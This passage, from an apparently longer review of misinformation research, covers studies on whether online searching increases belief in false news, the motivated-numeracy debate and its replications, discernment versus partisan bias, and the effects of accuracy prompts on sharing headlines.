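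Aslett and colleagues used full articles. Each day they picked the most popular new article from each of five groups of outlets: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, and low-quality outlets that leaned liberal, leaned conservative or had no clear leaning. In four of the experiments, participants saw the articles within two or three days of publication, usually before any fact-check was available. The researchers therefore hired six professional fact-checkers and treated their most common verdict as correct. Participants said whether an article's central claim was true, was false or misleading, or could not be determined. Those in the search condition first had to look for evidence from another source.

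The table shows how much more often people rated articles as true when they had searched, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with other people | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 3. As 2, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not distinguishable from zero) |
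| 5. As 1, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in all five experiments. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one as true changed their answer to "false or misleading".

But searching also tended to increase belief in true articles. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so the difference score improved slightly. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more, so the score got worse. Together, the results suggest that searching mainly made people more willing to believe what they had read, but they do not show that it consistently made people worse at telling true articles from false ones. This is still a bad result for advice meant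 to protect people from false news.

### What the searches turned up

The fifth experiment may help explain why this happened. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the top ten Google results for those in the search condition. Aslett and colleagues then checked the news sites in those results against NewsGuard, a service whose journalists rate how reliable websites are. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one.

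The increase in belief was concentrated among people who got unreliable search results. People whose results contained at least 10% unreliable links were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched, while people who saw only very reliable sites were not. The links may not have caused this difference, because search results depend on what people type, and people who type a false headline word for word may differ from others in how easily they believe it.

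The words people typed strongly affected the results they saw. In about 9% of searches, people entered the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the gap arises because these searches tend to find the original article again, but excluding that article, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so only outlets that repeated the claim came up. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a data void.

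The size of the effect is uncertain. In the fifth experiment, which found the largest increase, 62% of people in the search condition dropped out, compared with 20% of the others. Those who stayed were similar to the others in age, education and so on, but could have differed in ways that nobody measured. The fact-checkers also disagreed fairly often about which articles were false. The effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed on, which suggests that searching is most likely to mislead people about claims that even professionals find hard to judge.

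A smaller study found the opposite effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated how credible a misleading video was, searched online and then rated it again. Their average rating of its content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had not found the videos very credible to begin with, and some might have lowered their ratings on a second look even without searching. Both studies could still be right if the effect of searching depends on what people find, as the data from the browser extension suggest.

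### Good reasoning from poor material

Aslett and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that people judge headlines better when they have time to think. Participants with time to think relied on what they already knew, which was often enough to reject a far-fetched story. Participants who searched also had new evidence, some of it bad, and bad evidence can mislead even someone who reasons well.

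Suppose a reader thinks a story has a 30% chance of being true and then finds it on two other websites. If each site is twice as likely to carry the story when it is true as when it is false, and the two sites checked it independently, the odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, or 63%. But low-quality outlets often copy each other's stories. If both sites copied the original, finding the story there is no evidence that it is true, and the reader should stay at 30%. A reader who does the calculation correctly but wrongly assumes that the sites are independent will believe a false story more than someone who never looked it up.

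Memory can mislead people in a similar way. In Sultan and colleagues' time-pressure experiment, people were much more inclined to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and this tendency was slightly stronger among those who could take their time. Having seen a claim before is weak evidence that it is true, especially if the claim spread widely because it is false and shocking. Political loyalties also affect how people judge headlines. Extra time did not reduce this effect in either experiment, and psychologists disagree about whether people who reason well are better at setting their loyalties aside or at defending them.

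## Does reflection serve the truth or the reader's own side?

Someone who reasons well can use that skill to test a claim or to defend a belief they already hold. *Does Thinking Help Stop Fake News?*, an essay from the American radio programme Philosophy Talk, calls people "reason optimists" if they expect reasoners mostly to test claims and "reason pessimists" if they expect them mostly to defend their beliefs. The optimists' view is close to the lack-of-reasoning account, and the pessimists' view is close to the motivated-reflection account.

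Studies of headlines so far favor the view that reflection serves the truth. Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to believe fewer of their own side's false headlines. The best-known evidence that reflection serves the reader's own side comes from a different task, in which people interpret a table of numbers.

### Why a good reasoner might defend a false belief

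A voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can affect how the voter's friends and colleagues treat them. Starting from this difference, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that people engage in identity-protective cognition, interpreting evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their groups.

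The argument begins with factual questions, such as whether gun bans reduce crime, where a person's answer has become a sign of which group they belong to. Being wrong does a person almost no harm, because one person's opinion doesn't change policy, but disagreeing with their group may lose them trust, friends or even work. It therefore makes sense for each person to believe what their group believes, although everyone is worse off if the public can't agree on the facts. People who are good with evidence have the same incentive and are better at finding support for their group's position, so the best reasoners should disagree the most on these questions.

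Kahan and colleagues think that few questions divide people politically. Democrats and Republicans don't disagree about whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, for example, and on such questions better reasoners should be more accurate. On questions that do divide people, they cite surveys in which those who understand science best are the most polarised over climate change and nuclear power. But those people may also have read more political news, so the surveys can't show that reasoning caused the polarisation.

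### One table of numbers, two stories

Kahan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults in 2013. Participants saw the results of an invented study and had to say which of two conclusions the results supported. For some, the study tested a cream for skin rashes. For others, it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. This is the version in which gun bans reduce crime, with the numbers from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*:

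| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The table has more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one, so the right comparison is between shares. Crime increased in 223 of 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of 128 cities without one (84%), so cities with a ban did better. Most people instead compare 223 with the other 75 cities that had a ban, or with the 107, and conclude that bans increase crime. Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that bans increase crime and the tempting answer was that bans reduce it. The skin-cream problem also came in two versions.

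Participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. The test included the three original CRT problems, so it partly measured analytic thinking, though it depended more on arithmetic than most tests of analytic thinking do.

59% of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream versions, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and about 75% of the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly. In the gun versions, only 57% of the top tenth did. The next table shows how much more likely a highly numerate person (seven questions right) was than a less numerate one (three right) to interpret the gun data correctly, in percentage points with 95% margins of error.

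| | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer suits their side | +32 (±20) | +21 (±16) |
| Correct answer suits the other side | +11 (±20) | +3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped only when the correct answer was welcome. Kahan and colleagues argue that people settled for the tempting answer if they liked it and looked harder if they didn't, and that those who looked harder and were good with numbers found the mistake. As a result, people whose side the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than people whose side it did not, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. They call this effect motivated numeracy.

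The 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 36. In this experiment, the one pessimists cite most, numerate people were at least as accurate as less numerate people in every version, including those about guns. The partisan gap grew because numerate people on one side got the right answer more often, while numerate people on the other side did about as badly as everyone else.

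### What the lack-of-reasoning account predicts

Supporters of the lack-of-reasoning account can accept that people favour their own side, but they deny that reasoning makes this worse. If they are right, people who reflect more should be better at telling true claims from false ones, whether the claims are congenial (suit their side) or uncongenial. In the gun problem, numeracy should help about equally in both rows of the table above.

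One could even expect numeracy to reduce the partisan gap. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* that people who can work out what a table shows don't need to fall back on what they already believe, as others may.

The "lazy" and "biased" accounts are more alike than they sound. As Philosophy Talk notes, laziness can be biased, because people examine the other party's news closely but accept their own party's news without checking it. Kahan and colleagues describe their numerate participants in almost the same way, as people who stopped thinking once they had an answer they liked. The two accounts predict different results when people think hard about every claim, including the ones they like. The extra thought should shrink the partisan gap if partisans mostly fail to check what they like, but widen it if they use that thought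 to defend their views.

### Did the result replicate?

Later attempts to repeat the gun experiment have mostly failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The success was Nurse and Grant's 2020 study of how Australians interpret data about climate change.

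*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reported one of the early failures to replicate the effect. Participants did interpret data in ways that suited their politics, but the numerate ones did not do so more than others. Kahan replied in an email to the pair, which the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He objected that their study differed from his in important respects, including the number of participants and how much they varied in numeracy and politics. He had a point about sample size, because an effect only just distinguishable from zero among 1,111 people could easily go undetected in a smaller group, particularly if few of its members were highly numerate or strongly partisan.

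Larger studies have since dealt with much of this objection. In 2021, Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, meaning they published their plan before collecting data. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* reports that they had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the partisan gap. Researchers disagree on how to classify this study. Stagnaro and colleagues list it as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists it among the studies that did not find the effect.

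Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own replication to address Kahan's criticisms. They recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and divided the participants among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

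People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, so partisanship did affect how they interpreted the data. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the correct answer suited their politics (a coefficient of 0.111) or not (0.110). On taxation, the pattern resembled Kahan's, but on gun control, the original topic, it leaned the other way. There, having a correct answer that suited their politics raised accuracy by about 19 points among people below the median for numeracy, compared with 2 points among people above it. Neither topic's pattern was statistically significant, and with five topics some variation in both directions is likely by chance.

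In *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), people evaluated two invented studies with opposite results. More numerate people treated the two studies more equally. The evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the study that matched their own attitude. Need for cognition made no difference to either outcome.

The evidence that people interpret data in their own side's favour is much stronger than the evidence that numerate people do this more than others. The large replications don't rule out a small effect, or an effect on some topics, but they make it hard to treat motivated numeracy as a general rule about how clever people reason about politics.

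### Can prior beliefs explain it without a motive?

In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a separate objection that would apply even if the result had always replicated. People on different sides of politics usually start with different beliefs about the facts, and even someone with no loyalty to either side should take their existing beliefs into account. If better reasoners rely more on what they already believe, they will disagree more even when nobody is protecting an identity.

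Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a study of gun bans would find that they reduce crime. Her quick look at the table suggests that they increase it, and she knows that her quick looks at such tables are right only 60% of the time. The chance that this one is right is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

so she has good reason to check. Another reader, who is 80% sure that a study would find that bans increase crime, takes the same quick look. For him the chance is

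(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%

and he can reasonably move on. If both readers are good with numbers, she will find the mistake and he won't. If neither is, her extra check won't help, and both will be wrong. This is the pattern that Kahan and colleagues found, although neither reader cares what anyone else thinks.

One of Kahan and colleagues' own results suggests that expectations matter a lot. Participants with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be correct when the data showed that gun bans increase crime than when the data showed the opposite. The researchers had not predicted this. They suggest that many people of all political views already expected gun bans to fail.

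The usual experiments can't separate the effects of prior beliefs from those of motives. Researchers can randomly assign which conclusion a table supports, but they can't randomly assign people's politics or prior beliefs. If most Democrats already think that gun bans reduce crime, then a table supporting that conclusion suits their side and also confirms what they expected. Headline experiments have the same problem. A Republican who rejects a story about a Republican scandal may be protecting the party or may think the story unlikely, given what they have read before.

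Stagnaro and colleagues measured participants' prior beliefs and found that people were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched those beliefs. Adjusting for prior beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so identity seems to matter beyond the beliefs they measured. But a short questionnaire measures beliefs only roughly, and the influence of any beliefs it missed would still look like an effect of identity. Numerate people did not rely on their prior beliefs more than others did, so this study doesn't support Tappin and colleagues' alternative explanation of Kahan's result either.

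Showing that prior beliefs matter wouldn't rule out motives, which may have shaped those beliefs. Someone may have formed their beliefs about guns through years of reading only what their friends approve of, and could now be reasoning impartially from those biased beliefs.

### Separating discernment from partisan bias

Both accounts can be partly right, because discernment (telling true headlines from false ones) is distinct from response bias (a general tendency to call headlines true or false). Analytic thinkers might be more discerning about both sides' headlines and also show a larger gap than other people between how readily they accept congenial headlines and uncongenial ones. Sultan and colleagues found both in their pooled analysis.

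People with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and their advantage was about the same whether or not the headlines suited their side (difference 0.04, 95% credible interval −0.06 to 0.14). People of all kinds were more inclined to call a headline true if it suited their side, by 0.29. This partisan bias was somewhat stronger among people with higher CRT scores (coefficient for the difference 0.16, 0.09 to 0.24).

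To see what these numbers mean together, take again the two readers who are one standard deviation below and above the average CRT score. Suppose that the congenial and uncongenial headlines they see are one unit apart on Sultan and colleagues' scale. If we leave out the effects that the analysis could not distinguish from zero, the estimates give roughly these percentages of headlines that each reader would call true:

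| | Less analytic reader | More analytic reader |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits the reader's side | 40% | 24% |
| False, suits the other side | 32% | 14% |
| True, suits the reader's side | 73% | 79% |
| True, suits the other side | 65% | 67% |

The more analytic reader treats the two sides more unequally, with gaps of 10 and 12 points compared with 8 for the less analytic reader. But they believe far fewer false headlines, including those that favor their own side. They even believe fewer of these than the less analytic reader believes of the other side's. Their bias does the most harm on unwelcome true headlines, which they judge hardly any better than the less analytic reader does.

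Sultan and colleagues recommend treating the 0.16 with caution because it is small. Its size could explain why small studies missed the effect, but not why large ones did. Sultan and colleagues suspect that some of the conflict comes from studies using similar names for different things. For example, researchers have measured reasoning ability by numeracy, education, intelligence and the CRT. The interaction also doesn't show a motive. Congenial headlines may be more familiar, and familiarity makes people much more likely to call a headline true, so Sultan and colleagues say that familiarity could account for part or even all of the partisan bias.

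### Which people are most biased?

If motives cause partisan bias, people with the strongest motives should be the most biased. Hubeny and colleagues tested this by measuring 15 traits and three separate reasons why someone might believe a false claim, which they call truth sensitivity (discernment, or d'), acceptance threshold (response bias, or c) and myside bias. They calculated myside bias as the difference between a person's thresholds for uncongenial and congenial claims, so zero means that the person applies the same threshold to both. Myside bias averaged 0.66 for political headlines and 0.90 for claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

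All three measures helped predict who would believe false claims. For political headlines, the acceptance threshold more strongly predicted belief in falsehoods that suited a person's own side than discernment or myside bias did. The table shows how five of the traits correlated with each measure, first in the political study (274 people) and then in the vaccine study (222 people).

| Trait | Truth sensitivity | Acceptance threshold | Myside bias |
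|---|---|---|---|
| CRT score | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.02, −0.01 | 0.11, −0.12 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.15, 0.08 | 0.13, −0.12 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.14, −0.48 | −0.23, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Finding nonsense profound | −0.25, −0.22 | −0.14, −0.07 | −0.25, −0.02 |
| Need to belong | −0.13, 0.12 | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.13, −0.16 |

People with a stronger conspiracy mentality, the tendency to explain events by secret plots, showed worse discernment in both studies. So did people more inclined to find nonsense profound, which was measured with randomly generated sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." Further analysis suggested that the links between discernment and the first four traits in the table came mostly from one underlying trait, which Hubeny and colleagues call reflective open-mindedness.

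Reflective people were clearly more discerning, but no trait was reliably related to the acceptance threshold or to myside bias. Hubeny and colleagues' samples were so small that they could easily have missed an effect as weak as the one Sultan and colleagues found. It is more surprising that open-minded thinking did not go with less myside bias in either study, because psychologists devised the idea partly to describe people who avoid favouring their own side.

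Identity-protective cognition did not do well in this test either. People who care most about fitting in have the most to lose by disagreeing with their group, so they should show more myside bias. Instead, those with a high need to belong showed slightly less, and even that link could not be distinguished from zero after adjustment for people's party or vaccine attitudes. How strongly people identified with those who share their views made no difference (0.00 and 0.04). The prior-beliefs explanation did no better. Intellectually humble people, who admit that they might be wrong, should hold weaker prior beliefs and therefore show less myside bias, but humility was only weakly related to it (−0.09 and −0.08). Hubeny and colleagues conclude that either both explanations are incomplete or these traits are too loosely connected to motives and beliefs to test the explanations.

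### What would settle the dispute?

Researchers on both sides have evidence that people favour claims that suit their politics, and that better reasoners are more accurate when politics isn't involved. Neither Kahan's experiment nor the later ones suggest that good reasoners are less accurate overall on political questions. The researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes partisan bias somewhat worse, and whether that bias comes from loyalty or from different beliefs about the facts.

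Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023), in *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, reviewed 87 articles and concluded that the role of motivated reasoning "should not yet be dismissed". They distinguish between being distracted from analytic thinking and being distracted while doing it. Someone angry at a headline may not think about it at all, or may think hard about how to answer the other side instead of whether the headline is true. They argue that only thinking aimed at the truth protects people from false news, but a CRT score doesn't measure what a person's thinking is aimed at.

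A decisive experiment would have to vary beliefs, motives and reflection separately. It could use an invented policy, so that nobody starts with an opinion about it. Researchers would randomly give participants early evidence for or against the policy, which sets their prior beliefs, and randomly tell them which party supports it. Party support is also evidence to people who trust the party, so the researchers would need to vary the motive alone too. They could tell half the participants that other members of their party will see their answers and the other half that their answers are private. To vary reflection, they would have some participants judge true and false claims about the policy quickly and others spend several minutes on them.

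If reflection serves the reader's own side, the extra time should widen the gap between readers' thresholds for accepting congenial and uncongenial claims, especially when fellow party members are watching. If the gap comes from prior beliefs, it should depend on the early evidence, and an audience should make little difference. If the problem is a lack of reasoning, more time should help readers tell true claims from false ones, whichever party the claims come from, without widening the gap.

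Such an experiment would need several thousand participants because the disputed effect is small. It would also have to make people think for longer than in experiments such as Bago and colleagues', because taking a second look at a headline may not involve enough thought to build a good defence of a false belief.

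## Do accuracy prompts make people more discerning?

An accuracy prompt is a brief reminder to consider whether content is accurate. In most experiments, prompts made people slightly less willing to share false headlines but hardly changed their willingness to share true ones. These experiments measured sharing, which differs from belief because people often share headlines they would call false if asked.

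### Sharing without believing

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed 36 political headlines, half of them false, to about 1,000 Americans who sometimes share political content. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and the others whether they would consider sharing it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people said "yes" to one kind of headline than to another.

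| | "Is it accurate?" | "Would you share it?" |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines compared with false ones | 55.9 | 5.9 |
| Headlines for the reader's side compared with the other side's | 10.1 | 19.3 |

A headline's truth strongly affected whether people called it accurate, but barely affected whether they would share it. For example, 15.7% of Republicans rated the false headline "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests" as accurate, while 51.1% said they would consider sharing it.

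Pennycook and colleagues tested three explanations for why people share false news:

- **Confusion:** people believe that the story is true.
- **Preference:** people care more about other things, such as helping their side, so they share the story even if they know it is false.
- **Inattention:** people care about accuracy but aren't thinking about it when they decide what to share.

Confusion about what is true can't fully explain why people share false headlines, since participants were about twice as likely to say they would share a false headline that suited their side (37.4%) as to rate one accurate (18.2%). It is harder to rule out that people care about other things more than accuracy. When asked how important it is to share only accurate news, participants most often answered "extremely important", but they may not have meant it.

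In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues estimated how much each explanation contributes. The control group said only whether they would share each headline, while a second group rated each headline's accuracy first. For every 100 false headlines the control group was willing to share, the second group was willing to share about 49. The researchers attribute the difference of about 51 to inattention. The second group had rated about 33 of the 49 as accurate, which the researchers attribute to confusion, and about 16 as inaccurate, which they attribute to preference.

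They devised this analysis after collecting the data, and it may overstate inattention. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to then say they would share it. The analysis would count that as inattention, even if they knew all along that it was false.

### The limited-attention model

The supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* turns the inattention account into a formula. The value that a person expects to get from sharing a story x is

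U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

- F(x) is how false the story seems to the person, from 0 (completely true) to 1 (completely false).
- C₂(x) to C_k(x) are the story's other features, such as how funny it is or how well it suits the person's politics.
- β_F is how much the person dislikes sharing false stories, and β₂ to β_k are how much they care about each of the other features.
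- Each a is 1 if the person is thinking about that feature at the moment and 0 if not.

Standard economic models of choice set every attention weight a to 1, so people weigh everything they care about in every decision. Pennycook and colleagues instead assume that people can think about only a few features at once. They use three features (falsity, politics and humour) and assume that people consider two at a time. Let p be the probability that falsity is one of the two.

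Suppose a woman sees a funny story that suits her politics but seems completely false, so all three features equal 1. Her weights for politics, humour and accuracy are β_P, β_H and β_F, and β_F is the largest. In the simplest version of the model, she shares the story if U(x) is above zero. If she is thinking about accuracy, U(x) is either β_P − β_F or β_H − β_F, both of which are negative, so she doesn't share it. If she isn't, U(x) is β_P + β_H, which is positive, so she does. She therefore shares the story with probability 1 − p, and a prompt that raises p from 60% to 70% reduces her chance of sharing it from 40% to 30%.

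If she instead cares less about accuracy than about politics or humour, U(x) is positive whichever two features she considers, so she always shares the story, with or without a prompt. An experiment with prompts can therefore separate inattention from preference.

Pennycook and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of the model to two of their experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.86 and 0.80 with how willing people were to share each headline, and in the best fit, people valued accuracy at least as much as politics. The model explains why a prompt could work, but it doesn't reliably measure how often people think about accuracy. A variant in which people attend more to what they value fitted equally well, but its estimates of how often participants considered accuracy were 7% of the time in one experiment and 61% in the other.

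### What the survey experiments found

In three experiments, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare another study. All participants then said how likely they would be to share each of 20 or 24 political headlines on Facebook. The prompt was subtle, so participants had little reason to think the researchers wanted them to favor accurate headlines.

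In 2022, Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 American experiments that their group had run on accuracy prompts between 2017 and 2020, including those with disappointing results. The experiments used different prompts, with headlines about politics or COVID-19. The table shows how the prompts changed people's willingness to share the headlines, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Participants | False headlines | True headlines |
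|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 727 | −0.055 | −0.002 |
| Second experiment | 780 | −0.058 | +0.007 |
| Third experiment | 671 | −0.082 | −0.027 |
| All 20 experiments | 26,863 | −0.034 | +0.006 |

None of the changes for true headlines is distinguishable from zero. The first three rows include only people who said they sometimes share political content. The reductions for false headlines were smaller when everyone was included. In the third experiment, some participants rated how funny a headline was instead of how accurate. This had no clear effect on what they would share, so rating a headline is not enough by itself.

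The prompts mainly made people more discerning about what they were willing to share, rather than more reluctant to share in general. Across the 20 experiments, average willingness to share fell from 0.341 to 0.309 for false headlines and rose from 0.396 to 0.404 for true ones. If we treat these averages as percentages, which is a rough approximation, d', the measure of discernment, rises from about 0.15 to 0.26, while c, the measure of response bias, rises only from 0.34 to 0.37.

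Pennycook and Rand describe the improvement as a 72% increase in sharing discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. The percentage is large because the gap was tiny before the prompt. Even after a prompt, it was less than 0.10. By comparison, people who judged accuracy in the 2021 study said "yes" to true headlines 56 percentage points more often than to false ones. The scales differ, but prompts clearly leave most of the difference in discernment between judging and sharing in place.

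### Did other researchers find the same?

In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021), Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated an experiment from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*. They found no effect of the accuracy prompt with 701 participants, but a small one after adding 882 more. The gap between willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it (p = 0.017, uncorrected). In a news release from the Association for Psychological Science, Roozenbeek called the effect "small and fleeting" and suggested that it might fade quickly or depend on people's politics.

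Pennycook and Rand say that adding this replication to their 20 experiments hardly changes the result. Pooling every experiment from one group avoids the bias that comes from publishing only successes, but the result could still depend on how that group selects headlines or words its questions.

Researchers have also tested accuracy prompts outside the United States. *Understanding and Combatting Online Misinformation Across 16 Countries on Six Continents* (2023) tested over 34,000 people. An accuracy prompt reduced their sharing of false claims by 9.4%, according to Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. That is close to the 10% reduction in the pooled American experiments. Among Facebook Messenger users in Kenya and Nigeria, an accuracy prompt reduced intentions to share misinformation by 4.5%, while tips for spotting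 misinformation reduced them by 7.5%.

### Politics and decay

Researchers who disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work for Republicans, including van der Linden, Pennycook and Rand, analysed the data together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel, Rathje and colleagues, 2024). They combined 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and ran 70 versions of the analysis, so that the answer would not depend on one side's choices. Prompts improved sharing discernment in all 70. In about half, they appeared to work slightly less well for Republicans and Trump voters, but they still had an effect on these groups.

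The effect of accuracy prompts depends partly on who takes part. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis, the prompts worked less well for Republicans recruited through MTurk, but the more representative samples showed no clear difference by party.

Eight of the pooled experiments recorded the order in which people saw the headlines. In these, prompts increased the gap between true and false headlines by 0.065 for the first four headlines and by 0.045 for the rest. The effect weakened a little but lasted through a session of 20 to 30 headlines. These results don't show whether it would last until the next day.

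### Trials on social media

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a prompt on Twitter. They identified users who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. They followed these users from accounts with names such as CookingBot and recruited 5,379 who followed back. They then sent each user a private message asking how accurate a single non-political headline was. They chose the date of each message at random so they could compare users who had just received one with users who had not yet received one.

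The researchers scored each news site from 0 to 1 using fact-checkers' ratings. Before the message, the sites that users linked to averaged 0.34, a little below Fox News at 0.39. In the 24 hours after the message, the average rose by 0.007, or about 2%. The estimated increase is about 5% if we leave out days on which users would not have tweeted news links anyway. The improvement came only from plain retweets, not from posts that users had written or commented on themselves. This supports the inattention account, because people presumably think less about a retweet than about a post they write.

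The researchers abandoned their planned analyses after realising that days without tweets would bias the results. They ran 192 alternative analyses instead, and 82% of them showed a significant improvement. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular choice of analysis, but the 192 analyses are not independent confirmations because they all used the same data.

In a later preprint, not yet peer reviewed, Lin and colleagues tested accuracy prompts as advertisements, a format closer to what a platform might use. A team at Meta ran a trial on Facebook in early 2023, and academics ran four experiments on Twitter in 2021 and 2022. On Facebook, the researchers measured whether a user shared any post that fact-checkers, a panel of users or an automated classifier had flagged as misinformation. On Twitter, they mostly counted retweets of links to low-quality sites.

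| Trial | Users | Change in misinformation sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, hour after the first ad | 33 million | −1.8% |
| Same, recent sharers of misinformation only | 6.5% of the above | −2.6% |
| Facebook, full three weeks | 33 million | not distinguishable from zero |
| Twitter, three experiments with recent sharers | 75,763 | −3.7% |
| Twitter, fourth experiment, no recent sharers | 81,290 | +1.6% (not distinguishable from zero) |
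| Twitter, all four experiments | 157,053 | −0.8% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Only about 60% of the Twitter users assigned to see the advertisements in the first three experiments saw any. Lin and colleagues estimate that the reduction among those who did was 6.3%.

They emphasise the results for recent sharers, reasonably, because a prompt can't stop people from sharing misinformation they weren't going to share. The Facebook results show the same pattern. But the positive finding on Twitter depends on leaving out the largest experiment. One of the remaining three also used an odd measure, counting hashtags linked to a Canadian protest against vaccine rules, such as #freedomconvoy. These hashtags express support for a cause, which can't be true or false. However, counting links to low-quality sites gave similar results.

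The prompts probably had no effect over three weeks on Facebook because each person saw them only about three times. Twitter users received about three a day, and the effect did not fade during campaigns lasting eight days to three weeks. Repetition seems to matter in surveys too. Combining or repeating prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 16.5%, compared with 8.2% for a single rating task.

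Neither trial clearly showed that prompts made people share less of everything. On Facebook, prompts reduced misinformation posts by about 3% and other posts by a statistically insignificant 0.6%. The Twitter result is less clear because prompts did not significantly reduce either other posts or the fraction of tweets that were low quality.

Effects this small are hard to distinguish from noise. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports advertising experiments with 967,640 Twitter users that tested a different intervention, a video about emotional manipulation. The video made no meaningful difference to what users shared. The experiments also showed that measuring the effect over one hour, six hours or a day could produce opposite results, each statistically significant. The Facebook result comes from a one-hour window, so it would be more convincing if another team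 replicated it with the same window chosen in advance.

### What a prompt can't change

An accuracy prompt directs attention to accuracy, but it doesn't tell people which claims are true or teach them how to find out. In the limited-attention model, it raises p but doesn't change F(x), how false a story seems.

Suppose the woman who cares most about accuracy sees another false story that is funny and suits her politics. This one seems completely true to her, so F(x) is 0. If she thinks about accuracy, U(x) is β_P or β_H, both positive, so she shares the story every time, however large p is. A prompt can stop her from sharing a false story only if she could already tell that it was false. It would also make her less willing to share a true story that seems false.

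For 15 of the 20 pooled experiments, Pennycook and Rand had other people's ratings of how accurate each headline seemed. The prompt reduced sharing more for headlines that seemed less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.77. They conclude that prompts won't help with misinformation that most of the audience believes. By the 2021 estimate, a third of false sharing happens because people believe the headline, which suggests that this limit is substantial even for headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked.

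People with higher CRT scores also responded more to prompts. This could be because they had more discernment to draw on, or because they read the prompt more carefully. Carefulness clearly matters, since prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. But even people who got every CRT question wrong improved somewhat, so a prompt doesn't require much analytic skill to work.

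### Prompts and persuasive arguments

Unlike someone scrolling through a news feed, someone weighing up an argument is already asking whether the claim is true, so p is close to 1 and a prompt can hardly raise it. If a false argument has convinced them, the claim now seems true to them, and a reminder about accuracy does nothing to change that. So if the model is right, prompts will do little to protect people from a persuasive false argument. A prompt might still help a listener who is enjoying the speaker's style and has stopped asking whether the argument is right.

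None of these experiments or trials tested that prediction. They used headlines or people's ordinary posts, and they measured sharing. A direct test would give people arguments for true and false claims, give only some of those people an accuracy prompt, and measure what they all believe afterwards.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Martel, Pennycook and Rand, in which advice to rely on reason did not help people who were already rating the accuracy of every headline. Extra time helped slightly in other experiments. So people who are already thinking about accuracy can still benefit from more thought, but a reminder may not be enough to make them think more.

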